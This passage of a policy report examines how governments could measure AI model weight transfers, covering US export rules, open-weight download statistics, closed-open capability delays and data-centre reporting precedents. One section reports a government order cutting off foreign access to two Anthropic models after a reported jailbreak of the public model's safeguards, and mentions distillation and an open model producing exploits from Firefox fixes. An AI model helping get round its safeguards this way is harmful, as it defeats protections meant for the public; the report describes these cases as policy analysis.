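|---|---|---|
| Export | Weights leave the United States | A developer sends a copy from Virginia to Ireland |
| Re-export | Weights go from one foreign country to another | The Irish data centre sends a copy to Brazil |
| In-country transfer | A new user or a new use within one foreign country | The Brazilian holder gives its copy to another Brazilian company |

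Under export law, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States also counts as an export to that person's home country and is called a *deemed export*.

The rule covered weights that had never been in the United States if a data centre abroad had used controlled American chips to train a large enough model. It also covered later versions of those weights that were fine-tuned or compressed. A total based on these licences would therefore have included some French or Japanese models, so it would not have measured American exports alone.

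The exception for allies in BIS (2025) allowed companies headquartered in the United States or a listed ally to receive weights without a licence almost anywhere, provided they kept them in a facility that met certain security guidelines. It did not cover facilities in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. Its reporting duty applied only to large shipments of chips, so companies did not have to report transfers of weights.

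This would have left a large gap in the statistics. Suppose an American developer installed a model in its own secure data centres in Japan, Brazil and India, and licensed a fourth copy to an Indian bank. Only the bank's copy would have needed a licence, so a count of licences would have included one of the four transfers and missed the three copies that the developer uses to serve foreign customers.

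### The repeal, and what replaced it

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, which it said would have stifled innovation and harmed relations with dozens of countries. BIS published two versions of the announcement, one saying it had "announced" the repeal and the other saying it had "initiated" the repeal.

An agency can't repeal a regulation by press release. GAO, which audits agencies for Congress, found in its decision *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (12 May 2026) that the regulation was still legally in effect, although officials were acting as if it were gone. GAO also found that the promise not to enforce the regulation was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress.

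The formal repeal took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the repeal removed classification 4E091, the provision on foreign-made weights, and the exception for allies. The classification had been in the regulations for 22 months, but BIS never enforced it. A licence table showing no exports of weights in that period would therefore mean only that nobody had to apply.

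The new rule controls chips instead. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre that it knows will provide more than 12 million units of *total processing performance* to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another embargoed country. This measure multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs roughly 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which makes 16,000 units, so the limit is about 750 H100s. At 40% utilisation, those chips would need just over a year to perform 10^25 operations.

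Officials may therefore learn more about who trains models on American chips abroad, but not where the weights go afterwards. If a Chinese company trained a model of more than 10^26 FLOP in Malaysia and copied the weights to Shanghai, the 2025 rule would have treated this as a re-export. No classification covers it now. Officials might have no record of the copy unless the licence for the chips contained a condition about weights.

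### The order of June 2026

At 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a government order to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreigners living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic shut off both models for every customer, presumably because it couldn't check its users' nationalities quickly enough. Its other models stayed available.

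Fable is a version of Mythos with extra safeguards for public use. The government believed that someone had found a *jailbreak*, a way around those safeguards. Gold reported for CNN, in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, that the warning about it had come from Amazon. Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said the technique had uncovered only minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find.

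On 26 June Anthropic said that the government was letting it provide Mythos 5 to some "trusted" American organisations, but foreign users were still shut out. Four days later the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, withdrew the order, and Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July. Lutnick wrote in a letter quoted in Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. According to Cybersecurity News (2026), the letter expressly removed the licence requirement for exports, re-exports, in-country transfers and deemed exports of the two models.

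The order was an "is informed" letter, which BIS can use to tell a single company that it now needs a licence for something. Lawfare explains that this lets officials act at once, without the public consultation that normally precedes a regulation. The letter to Anthropic became public only because Bloomberg obtained it and published it on 16 June.

The letter imposed a licence requirement on the two models by name, without using a classification number, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. It cited section 744.22 of the export rules, which covers military-intelligence users in certain countries such as China and Russia, and a provision that allows interim controls on emerging technologies. Section 744.22 is an odd basis for denying access to civilians in countries such as Canada, and the letter didn't explain what military-intelligence use the department had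 in mind.

The essay treats 4E091 as no longer in effect, but GAO had found a month earlier that it still was. Using the rule would have been awkward for the department, which had promised not to enforce it. It might not have worked anyway, since Anthropic has not disclosed whether either model took 10^26 operations to train. The rule also controlled weights, while nearly everyone the order affected was only sending questions to a model and reading the answers.

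### Is remote use an export?

The letter covered "sending or taking" the models out of the country and their "release" to foreign nationals. The essay in the Harvard Law Review argues that ordinary use of the models is neither. BIS wrote in a 2016 rule that possible access to a technology doesn't count as releasing it, and it has long treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. A user of Fable never sees its weights, design or source code. Letting foreign employees work directly with the weights, however, as a few do, is probably a release.

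The government's best reply concerns *distillation*, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of this. The essay answers that programmers can sometimes recover a program's source code from the version a computer runs, yet the rules on deemed exports expressly exclude that version. If the chance of slow and difficult extraction doesn't make a finished program a deemed export, it is hard to see why it should make a chatbot one.

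That seems right as a reading of the rules, though it doesn't make distillation harmless. A distilled model has its own weights, so no copy of the original crosses the border, and a count of weight transfers would miss this kind of spread too.

The Commerce Department withdrew its order a week after a company challenged it in court, but has since taken a stricter position on remote use. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) cites earlier official advice that providing computing power isn't an export because nothing passes to the user. The November rule makes a large exception to that advice for advanced chips, although Congress has not passed the bill that would clearly have authorised it.

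### What a count of copies would have shown

Suppose that Anthropic kept copies of Fable 5 in three foreign data centres throughout June. (The number is invented.)

| Measure | 11 June | 13 June | 27 June | 1 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of the weights abroad | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Transfers since the previous date | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Licence needed for foreign users | No | Yes | Yes | No |
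| Foreign customers able to use Fable 5 | Yes | No | No | Returning |

A statistic on copied weights would contain only the first two rows, which don't change. Anthropic had said Fable was deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and every foreigner among them lost access overnight. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain* says, "The technology remains centralized while the capability becomes globally available," but the capability can become unavailable just as quickly.

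A licence table might have missed the episode too. A company that switches a model off doesn't have to apply for a licence to export it, so there may have been no applications to count. The government also withdrew the order on the last day of June, so a quarterly snapshot of restrictions in force could have shown none.

The easiest remedy would be for BIS to publish each quarter how many "is informed" letters on AI models it had sent, how many models they covered and how long they stayed in force. The entry for that quarter would have been at least one letter, two models and 18 days. These letters are confidential, and if nobody had leaked this one, such a count might have been the only official sign of how the government was using the power. Developers could separately report how many countries each large model was available in, which most of them already make public.

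### Licence figures and the secrecy clause

In its annual reports to Congress, the Commerce Department gives the number of export licence applications and how many it approved, denied or returned without a decision. It has also published figures for individual countries, with the value of licensed trade and the main types of item. This works reasonably well for goods that have their own classification numbers. Weights no longer have one, so even if BIS licensed a transfer after another letter like the one in June, it could be counted only in a general total.

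Licence figures also help outsiders judge the department's performance. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports that BIS had been processing applications more slowly, amid staff turnover and a long government shutdown. Up-to-date quarterly figures would let an exporter or a member of Congress check this without relying on lawyers' impressions.

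Section 1761(h) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires the Department of Commerce to withhold information it obtains through licence applications or reporting requirements, unless the Secretary decides that releasing it is in the national interest. The department publishes totals, so it evidently doesn't think the section forbids them. But if only one developer had applied to export weights in a year, the department would have a legal reason to withhold the row for weights or merge it with another.

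The Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act of 2025 requires the Commerce Department to send two congressional committees an annual report on applications to export to companies that are on American restricted lists and are based or active in embargoed countries such as China. The report lists each application's applicant, item, customer, estimated value and decision. Those details are confidential. The Act exempts the report's aggregate statistics from confidentiality but does not require anyone to publish them. The first report was due in August 2026.

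The Act would help only slightly with weight transfers. It would cover an application to send weights to a blacklisted Chinese company, which officials would probably refuse, but not ordinary transfers to data centres in Ireland or Japan. It would not have covered the June order either, since few of the people who lost access are likely to have worked for blacklisted companies.

### Reports that exporters already file

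Part 743 of BIS's export rules comes closer to what a statistical series on weight transfers would need. It requires companies to report certain exports that did not need an individual licence, the kind that the 2025 exception for weights would have left out of licence statistics. Several of these reports serve the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which 42 countries coordinate their controls on arms and on goods with both civilian and military uses.

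Twice a year, exporters of the most sensitive dual-use items must tell BIS the classification number, the number of units and the destination country, except for sales to other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement. For conventional arms, BIS takes the quantity and the receiving country from customs declarations that exporters already file, so companies have no extra form to fill in. BIS passes these figures on for the Wassenaar exchange every six months and for a United Nations register every year.

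Part 743 also has a sensible rule for what to count as one unit, which seems hard to define for digital goods. The first export of a technology to a given recipient counts as one. Later exports to the same recipient count only if the type or scope of the technology changes. If a developer applied this rule to weights, installing a model on 5,000 servers in one company's data centre would count as one transfer, and replacing a corrupted file would not add to the count.

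The exchanges have gaps that a series on weights should avoid. The Wassenaar and arms reports leave out re-exports, so they record only the first transfer. Not all members of the arrangement are allies. Russia is a member, so an exporter wouldn't have to include a sale to Russia in its half-yearly report, although other controls would apply. Exporters also leave out releases to foreign nationals inside the United States.

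Newer sections of the rules show that BIS can require more reporting. Employers using a special licence for quantum technology must report which foreign employees from certain countries receive the technology, and report again within 30 days when one of them leaves. Chip factories report every quarter how many advanced chips they sold to certain designers. Since November, companies that send advanced chips without a licence to American-owned recipients in five countries, including Malaysia and Brazil, have had to report every month. A quarterly form for weights would not be unusually burdensome by comparison, but BIS would have to write a new reporting rule and probably a new definition of the item.

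### A table of weight transfers

The rule could cover closed-weight models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP and count one transfer when a recipient first receives a given model in a given country. It should include re-exports and copies that a developer sends to its own data centres. In an invented quarter, officials might then hold this table:

| Destination | Purpose | 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
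|---|---|---|---|
| Allied countries | Serving remote users | 14 | 6 |
| Allied countries | Customer runs its own copy | 9 | 1 |
| Allied countries | Government use or testing | 3 | 2 |
| Other countries | Serving remote users | 7 | 2 |
| Other countries | Customer runs its own copy | 4 | 1 |
| Other countries | Government use or testing | 1 | 0 |
| Embargoed countries and Macau | All purposes | 0 | 0 |

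The table covers 50 transfers and gives no names, but several cells would still reveal information about individual customers. The clearest case is the cell for the only customer outside the allied countries with a copy of a model above 10^26 FLOP. If a bank outside those countries had announced a private installation in the same quarter, its competitors would learn that it had bought one of the largest models, and could guess the developer and perhaps the price.

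Reporting the two transfers above 10^26 FLOP for serving users in the same countries could reveal where a data centre is. Few places outside the allied group have enough chips to run such a model for many customers, so readers could narrow down where the weights were.

The cells for government use are the most sensitive. Two large models went to governments or testers in allied countries. If one recipient was a safety institute that had publicly announced its tests, readers could infer that the other might be a defence or intelligence agency, and so discover a security arrangement. The one government transfer outside the allied group is risky for the same reason, though it involves a smaller model.

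BIS should therefore keep the detailed table and publish a simpler one, with destinations every quarter and the other categories once a year. With invented figures for the remaining quarters, it might look like this:

| Quarter | Allied countries | Other countries | Embargoed countries and Macau | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 35 | 15 | 0 | 50 |
| Second | 41 | 12 | 0 | 53 |
| Third | 38 | 19 | 0 | 57 |
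| Fourth | 46 | 14 | 0 | 60 |
| Year | 160 | 60 | 0 | 220 |

BIS could add below it that 150 of the year's 220 transfers were for serving remote users, 55 were copies that customers ran themselves and 15 were for government use or testing. It could report separately that 52 of the 220 involved models above 10^26 FLOP. Readers couldn't tell from these figures which large models went to governments, or in which quarter. Officials would still have to apply the ordinary rules of statistical disclosure control to check that no single developer accounted for nearly all the transfers in a cell.

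These figures measure new copies, but a holder may delete an old model when a new one arrives, so officials would also need to count deletions to know how many copies exist. Chip manufacturers that use a surviving exception must already keep a similar record of the controlled items that enter and leave each facility, and update it at least every six months.

The zeros in the column for embargoed countries are probably the most valuable figures in the table, because they would show the public that no developer had reported sending a large closed model to China. But if BIS published every zero and withheld the first nonzero figure, the blank would reveal that a transfer had taken place. It would be safer for BIS to commit in advance to publishing the yearly figure, whatever it is, and to give the destination, developer and purpose only in a confidential report to Congress. Stolen copies would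 need a separate line, since export reports wouldn't include them.

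## Open weights: counting releases and downloads

Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, displays a download count for each model, so the public can already follow this kind of weight transfer without asking developers or governments. But the counts are an imprecise measure of how far a model has spread, because someone can download a model once and copy it thousands of times, or download it thousands of times to the same machine. Researchers who use the counts have to decide what to discard, and their choices change the results a good deal.

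### What a download is

Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the site counts only requests for certain "query files", so that one copy of a model split into many files is not counted many times. Moonshot's Kimi K3, for example, takes up about 1.56 terabytes in 96 pieces, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, so counting every request would record 96 downloads for one copy. For many language models, the query file is a short settings file that software reads before it loads the weights. The count can therefore include programs that read only the settings, and it may miss people who fetch the weights directly.

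Much of the traffic is automatic. Programmers often test their code on a fresh machine, which downloads the model again each time. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, give the example of vLLM, a program for running language models. Its routine tests download OPT-125M, a small model with little real use. To limit such repeats, they count at most one download per user per day. Three invented cases show how much this helps:

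| Event | Raw downloads | One per user per day | New holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company downloads a model once and installs it on 5,000 of its servers | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A test program fetches a model 40 times a day for 30 days | 1,200 | 30 | 1 |
| A university downloads a model once and gives copies to 200 students | 1 | 1 | 201 |

The last column counts only first deliveries, as American export reports do. Hugging Face can evidently tell users apart well enough to remove repeats within a day, so it could probably count first downloads too. But it couldn't count copies that people pass on, or downloads from other sites such as ModelScope, a Chinese platform.

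Compressed versions complicate the count further. Volunteers *quantise* models, storing each weight in fewer bits so that the model fits on a smaller machine, and upload the result as a new model with its own download count. One person who tries the original and two compressed versions may count as three downloads.

In the forum post *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, a user who recorded download counts daily reported that the "all time" figure sometimes fell overnight, which a cumulative count should never do. An official series would need dated snapshots and a note explaining each revision.

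### Sixteen releases or two million

The number of open-weight releases depends almost entirely on what counts as a release. When Longpre and colleagues collected their data, Hugging Face held 1.88 million models. About a million of them had fewer than 200 downloads each and together accounted for 2.4% of all downloads. By contrast, a Mozilla report lists 16 notable open releases, according to Tom's Hardware.

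Downloads are heavily concentrated in a small number of models. Longpre and colleagues listed the 200 most downloaded models of each week from June 2020 to August 2025. Because many models appeared repeatedly, the lists contained only 2,875 different models, which received half of all downloads.

Most of the popular models are also small. The average model downloaded in 2025 had 20.8 billion parameters, but the median had only 406 million. By the six-operations formula, a model of median size would reach 10^25 FLOP only after training on about 4×10^15 tokens, more than 250 times the 15 trillion in the first section's example. A total for all downloads therefore mostly counts downloads of models that no compute threshold covers. To measure the spread of advanced capability, a government should separately count downloads of models trained with more than a stated amount of compute.

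### Two ways to clean the data

Longpre and colleagues used Hugging Face's internal logs, which outsiders can't normally see (several of the researchers work there). The logs cover 2.2 billion downloads over five years. To remove downloads by outdated software, the researchers counted a download in their main results only if the model was less than a year old at the time. This excludes most downloads of models like OPT-125M, but also downloads by people with good reason to keep using an older model, so it favours developers who release new models often. The logs also omit models that their owners had deleted or hidden before the researchers collected the data.

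*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 prominent language models from November 2023 to March 2026. To exclude unusual spikes from the historical data, Lambert and Brand take each model's *interquartile range*, the spread of the middle half of its daily counts, and use a multiple of 2.5 to decide which days are outliers. If the middle half of a model's daily counts ran from 8,000 to 12,000 downloads, the range would be 4,000, and by the usual form of this test any day above 22,000 would be an outlier. The method removes spikes caused by runaway software, but it can also discard a real rush of interest after a release.

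| | Longpre and colleagues | Lambert and Brand |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 851,000, of all kinds | About 1,500 language models |
| Repeated downloads | One per user per day | All counted |
| Outliers | Models over a year old left out | Spikes removed until July 2025, but not from August |
| Derived models | Credited to the uploader or, in some analyses, to the original developer | Counted separately, by original model |
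| China's share | 17.1% in the latest year | 56% of the total since 2023 |
| United States' share | 15.8% in the latest year | 35% of the total since 2023 |

The two Chinese shares differ partly because they have different denominators. Longpre and colleagues include image and speech models, and they assign no country to models from individual users or international online groups, which made up 57.6% of the latest year's downloads. Among downloads with an assigned country, China's share is 40% and the United States' is 37%. That lead is still much narrower than the one Lambert and Brand found, but their data runs seven months longer, and China's lead grew rapidly in those months.

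Some of that growth may be due to a change in method. Lambert and Brand stopped removing outliers in August 2025, shortly after China, by their count, overtook the United States in late July. Downloads of Qwen, the model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, rose from 325 million in September 2025 to 942 million in March 2026, so about two thirds of its total comes from unfiltered data. The change affected American models too, and would distort the comparison only if Chinese models attracted more automatic downloads. They may well, because Qwen owes much of its lead to small models, and Lambert and Brand acknowledge that automatic traffic inflates the counts of small models most.

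### The shift to Chinese models

Other evidence also supports the shift. Lambert and Brand counted new *derivatives*, models that people make by adapting an existing one. To limit spam and duplicates, they left out derivatives with five or fewer downloads and those that only repackage a model for local use. The share of new derivatives based on a Chinese model rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026, when the Qwen family alone accounted for 69% of new derivatives. A derivative is better evidence of use than a download because someone must have obtained the weights and adapted them, but the count depends on uploaders naming the base model.

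*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) looks at which models researchers use in their papers instead of counting downloads. In papers that relied on one model family, Qwen made up 49.9% of the open-weight choices and Chinese models together made up 60.5%. In Lambert and Brand's download data, the corresponding shares are 46% and 56%. The results are strikingly close for such different methods, although scientists are an unusual group of users.

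The pattern weakens among large models. Lambert and Brand compare each model's downloads with what is normal for its age and size. Two American models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, had 17 to 20 times the expected downloads, while the Chinese models DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM 4.7 had fewer than expected. Models small enough to run on a laptop account for much of the raw national totals. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had as many downloads as all the models from six other companies combined.

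Counts of use give yet another ranking. OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests on to many models, publishes the number of tokens each model handles. Chinese models' share of its open-weight traffic rose from 2.8% to over 70% in 14 months, but DeepSeek, with 31%, and the phone maker Xiaomi, with 27%, led in January 2026, not Qwen. Longpre and colleagues distrust this source because OpenRouter has a limited range of users and attracts requests for models that are hard to get elsewhere. Lambert and Brand's OpenRouter data also covers only the ten most popular open models each month.

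Whether a few developers dominate depends on who gets credit for a repackaged model. Economists measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of all market shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The ten leading uploaders in the latest year of Longpre and colleagues' data had download shares from 16.4% down to 2.2%. That gives a concentration index of roughly 0.05, which is very low on a scale where a monopoly scores 1. But the largest uploader, lmstudio-community, mainly repackages other developers' models, and three such groups accounted for over a fifth of downloads. If half of lmstudio-community's downloads were really Qwen models (an invented proportion), Qwen's share would rise from 4.6% to 12.8%. An official table should count downloads both by uploader and by original developer, because a repackager controls access to a model while its original developer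 decides what the model can do.

### What the counts leave out

None of these figures shows where the weights went. Both studies record the developer's country, so China's 56% covers downloads of Chinese models by people anywhere in the world. A table of weight transfers like the one in the previous section needs destinations. Hugging Face could probably estimate them from network addresses, although many users hide theirs or download through a cloud company in another country. Some developers, including Meta, require users to accept conditions or share information before downloading. Their records might help with those models, but Longpre and colleagues found that restricted models made up only a few per cent of downloads.

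The purpose of a download is even harder to establish, because downloads by a hospital, a student and a criminal group are all counted the same way. Official statistics could use surveys to cover lawful users, though few criminals would respond. Mozilla has already asked about 1,400 developers which models they use.

People who download a model's weights may still be unable to run it. Tom's Hardware reports that Mozilla's recommended set-up for Kimi K3 needs at least 64 AI chips, and that Mozilla calls the model open but says most people who have the weights can't run it. On a general index of capability, the best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top score, and the best one that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. Ordinary users can wait for smaller models to improve, which hasn't taken long so far. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August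 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware matched frontier models from a year earlier or less.

### The delay between closed and open models

Download counts describe the spread of a capability after developers have released it. The other half of the measurement is how long a capability stays behind closed doors first. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes the best open-weight model's score on a combined index of benchmarks and finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model scored at least as well:

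delay = today's date − date a closed model first reached the open model's score

On 3 December 2026 the leading open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

When Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, the delay was 64 days. It has grown by a day every day since and will keep doing so until someone releases a better open model. If that model came 90 days after Kimi's release, the delay would reach 154 days before falling, and would average 109 days over those 90 days. Anyone comparing delays needs to know whether they are release-day figures, current figures or averages.

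*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's October 2026 finding for Epoch AI, puts the delay at about twice Raschka's figure. Most of the difference seems to be because Barry measured only cybersecurity skills. When Epoch AI used its general index in May, it found an average delay of four months, close to Raschka's result. Delays in other areas vary too; for example, open models were about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about assembling IKEA furniture.

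Timing may also have contributed. The best open model in Barry's analysis was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out nearly three weeks after he published, and a single strong release can shorten the delay by months.

The measured delay also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models trailed the frontier by 4 to 6 months on public tests but by 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, and those that are behind have the most to gain from doing so. If that explains the difference, indexes built on public tests make open models look closer to the frontier than they are.

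Using the same test for comparisons over several years can also mislead, because once the leading closed model scores nearly 100%, an open model can catch up on that test while remaining well behind on harder work. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* therefore uses different tests for each period and scales the scores so that the best result is always 100. Llama 2 scored 39.9 against 75.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. By December 2024, DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 against 95.5 for GPT-4o. This method makes each comparison fairer, but the scores from different periods can't be combined into one continuous series.

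The delay has not shrunk steadily enough to forecast. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin used past delays to predict the day open models would catch up. On that day, Raschka found a gap of 93 days. Epoch AI's general figure rose slightly, from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026.

All these delays start when the public gets access to a closed model. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A government that tests models before release could measure the delay from an earlier date, which would give a longer, more useful figure. Even a long delay matters little for a skill that open models already have. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the update.

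### The monitoring plan of 2024

The American government received a proposal for measuring much of this in 2024. NTIA, the telecommunications agency within the Commerce Department, found too little evidence either to restrict open weights or to rule out restrictions for good. It recommended that the government monitor them in three steps:

1. Collect evidence on what open and closed models can do, who uses them and what harm might follow.
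2. Compare that evidence with thresholds set in advance.
3. Act when a threshold is crossed, for example by restricting access to some weights or by tightening controls on dangerous materials.

For every risk, officials would have kept a threshold, a list of possible responses and at least one *leading indicator*, a measure that gives warning before the harm is possible. NTIA gave special attention to the delay between closed and open models, which it called the "policymaking runway". This delay is the time officials have left to decide on restricting open weights. Restrictions work best before a capability appears in an open model, since nobody can reliably remove it afterwards.

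NTIA also wanted measures of adoption, such as the number of people and organisations using a model. It accepted FLOP as a first filter but warned that better methods would make any fixed FLOP threshold obsolete. By 2024, Meta's Llama 3 8B, which had too few parameters to meet the definition in the 2023 reporting order, was outperforming the much larger Llama 2 70B on several benchmarks.

Only parts of the plan remain in place. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, assesses individual open models. It judged that GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, probably had the strongest cyber abilities of any open-weight model at its release, but was still significantly weaker than the best closed American models. The government does not appear to have published the indicators and thresholds that NTIA proposed, or a regular figure for the runway.

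*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a 2026 analysis by Britain's AI Security Institute, found that recent open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. According to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, the institute warned that the shorter gap leaves defenders less time to prepare for new kinds of attack.

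A threshold would have made that change harder to ignore. If the American government had promised in 2024 to review its policy whenever the runway in cybersecurity fell below six months, officials would have had to choose a measure in advance, then either hold the review or explain publicly why they hadn't. Britain's latest range is mostly below six months, while Epoch AI's October figure is just above it.

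## Precedents: data-centre energy, plutonium and arms transfers

Governments already run schemes in which companies or states report sensitive quantities and the public sees only some of the details. European data centres report their energy use, nine countries agreed to declare their civil plutonium every year, and the United Nations asks its members which heavy weapons they buy and sell. These quantities only partly resemble training compute and model weights. In all three schemes, the most visible weakness has been missing reports.

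### Energy use in European data centres

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) applies to data centres whose computing equipment can draw at least 500 kilowatts. Their operators must report figures on energy, water, floor area, waste heat and renewable power to a European database every year. Half a megawatt could run about 700 H100 chips if it powered nothing else. At 40% utilisation, they would perform 9×10^24 FLOP in a year, so the threshold happens to be close to the power needed to train a model of 10^25 FLOP in that time. However, operators don't have to report FLOP or how much of the computing is for AI.

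For each country and for the EU as a whole, the public can see the number of reporting data centres, their distribution by size, their total power, energy and water use, and their average efficiency. National averages for one type or size of data centre appear only if the group contains at least three centres. The Commission and national governments must keep each site's figures confidential.

The minimum of three data centres has two gaps. It doesn't apply to national totals, and in the first round Malta, Croatia, Hungary and Latvia each had only one reporting data centre. If the Commission followed the publication rules literally, the total for each of these countries would be a single site's figure, which the same regulation makes confidential. The rule also counts data centres instead of owners, so three sites belonging to one company would meet the minimum. A similar rule for training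 compute should count developers, because a total for three models from the same company would reveal that company's figure.

The first results appeared in July 2025 in the European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025), which consultants wrote. Although reporting was compulsory, only about a third of data centres had done it:

| Country | Estimated data centres | Reporting | Share |
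|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 456 | 335 | 73% |
| France | 264 | 133 | 50% |
| Netherlands | 192 | 85 | 44% |
| Ireland | 123 | 18 | 15% |
| Sweden | 103 | 7 | 7% |
| Romania | 59 | 0 | 0% |
| All 27 members | 2,199 | 770 | 35% |

The shares are approximate because the consultants took their estimates partly from an online directory that operators join voluntarily, and because German law also requires reports from some sites below 500 kilowatts. Six countries contributed no usable data. One of them, Estonia, sent figures for three data centres, but the consultants left them out because they were ranges rather than absolute numbers. A regulator that collects training compute only in bands would have the same trouble producing a total.

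The share of data centres that reported can also differ from their share of electricity use. The average reporting site used 19.8 gigawatt-hours, or about 15 terawatt-hours for all 770. The International Energy Agency puts the EU total for 2024 at 68 terawatt-hours, according to InfoCom's *Η Κομισιόν ενέκρινε κανονισμό για ετικέτες βιωσιμότητας στα κέντρα δεδομένων* (2026), a Greek trade report. The scheme therefore seems to have captured less than a quarter of the electricity, although its first round covered 2023 and the Agency's figure presumably includes small sites. For training compute, the gap between the share of developers reporting and the share of compute covered could be far greater, since one absent developer might account for half of the total.

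Some of the reported figures are also implausible. Average installed power was 17,075 kilowatts, against a median of 1,287. If the averages were right, the sites' computing equipment would have been using about 10% of installed power, compared with nearly 50% going by the medians. A single 10-megawatt site that entered its power in watts instead of kilowatts would have raised the average by about 13,000 kilowatts, enough to explain most of the gap. FLOP figures are just as vulnerable to such errors, because a developer that types 10^27 instead of 10^26 adds the equivalent of nine large training runs to the total.

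### The confidentiality clause

The Commission's first draft, from December 2023, would have published the data in aggregated form. Early in 2024, Microsoft and DigitalEurope, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, both proposed the same new article classifying each data centre's information as confidential. *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026) reported that the final text contained this article almost word for word. AlgorithmWatch's *Copy, paste, govern* sets Microsoft's wording beside the Commission's. A Commission spokeswoman denied verbatim copying in AFP's *EU denies bowing to tech lobby on data centre green impact* (2026), and the Commission maintains that confidentiality was always part of its proposal.

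Both accounts can be largely true. The draft already limited publication to totals, but the new article made a large addition by helping officials refuse freedom-of-information requests for data on individual sites. Ten legal scholars told Schmidt and Joyner that the article could breach EU transparency rules, in particular the EU's obligations under the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on public access to environmental information. The EU's own texts are also in tension, because an annex to the underlying directive requires governments to make operators publish figures for each site, as EUDCA, the European data-centre association, points out in a guide.

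According to Schmidt and Joyner's sources, Commission officials privately feared that operators would stop reporting if the public could see individual figures. The journalists responded by citing the scheme's participation rate, which they give as 36%. This is the clearest case of anyone using the results to hold the Commission, rather than a data centre, to account. A month later, 35 members of the European Parliament cited the investigation when they asked the Commission to drop the confidentiality clause (Joyner and Schmidt, 2026, *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint*). The participation rate doesn't refute the officials' fear, since even fewer operators might have reported without the clause, but it shows that confidentiality was not enough to make them comply. Uptime Institute's *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data*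 (2026) finds that worries about confidentiality compromised the second round as well, so some operators may not trust the promise of confidentiality.

In September 2026 the Commission adopted a partial remedy, subject to two months' scrutiny by Parliament and national governments. From August 2027, every reporting data centre would receive a public label. According to National Law Review's *European Commission Advances Data Center Sustainability Ratings* (2026), the label will grade efficiency from A to G using measures such as *power usage effectiveness*:

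power usage effectiveness = total energy ÷ energy used by computing equipment

A data centre with a score of 1.15 or less gets an A on its label. A 1-megawatt site and a 100-megawatt site can have the same score, and the label doesn't give total electricity use. Neighbours can therefore compare data centres without learning how much computing each one does. Training compute has no obvious equivalent, because people want to know the amount itself. A regulator could still publish a named model's band and keep the exact figure confidential.

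### American surveys

Texas offers better evidence that confidentiality helps. This year the state's grid operator, ERCOT, sent data-centre projects a survey of more than 250 questions, and 95% of the projects replied on the understanding that ERCOT would publish only totals. When ERCOT then asked for permission to release individual answers, only six of more than 400 projects were willing, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). Officials thought exact locations were part of the problem and offered to publish only the county.

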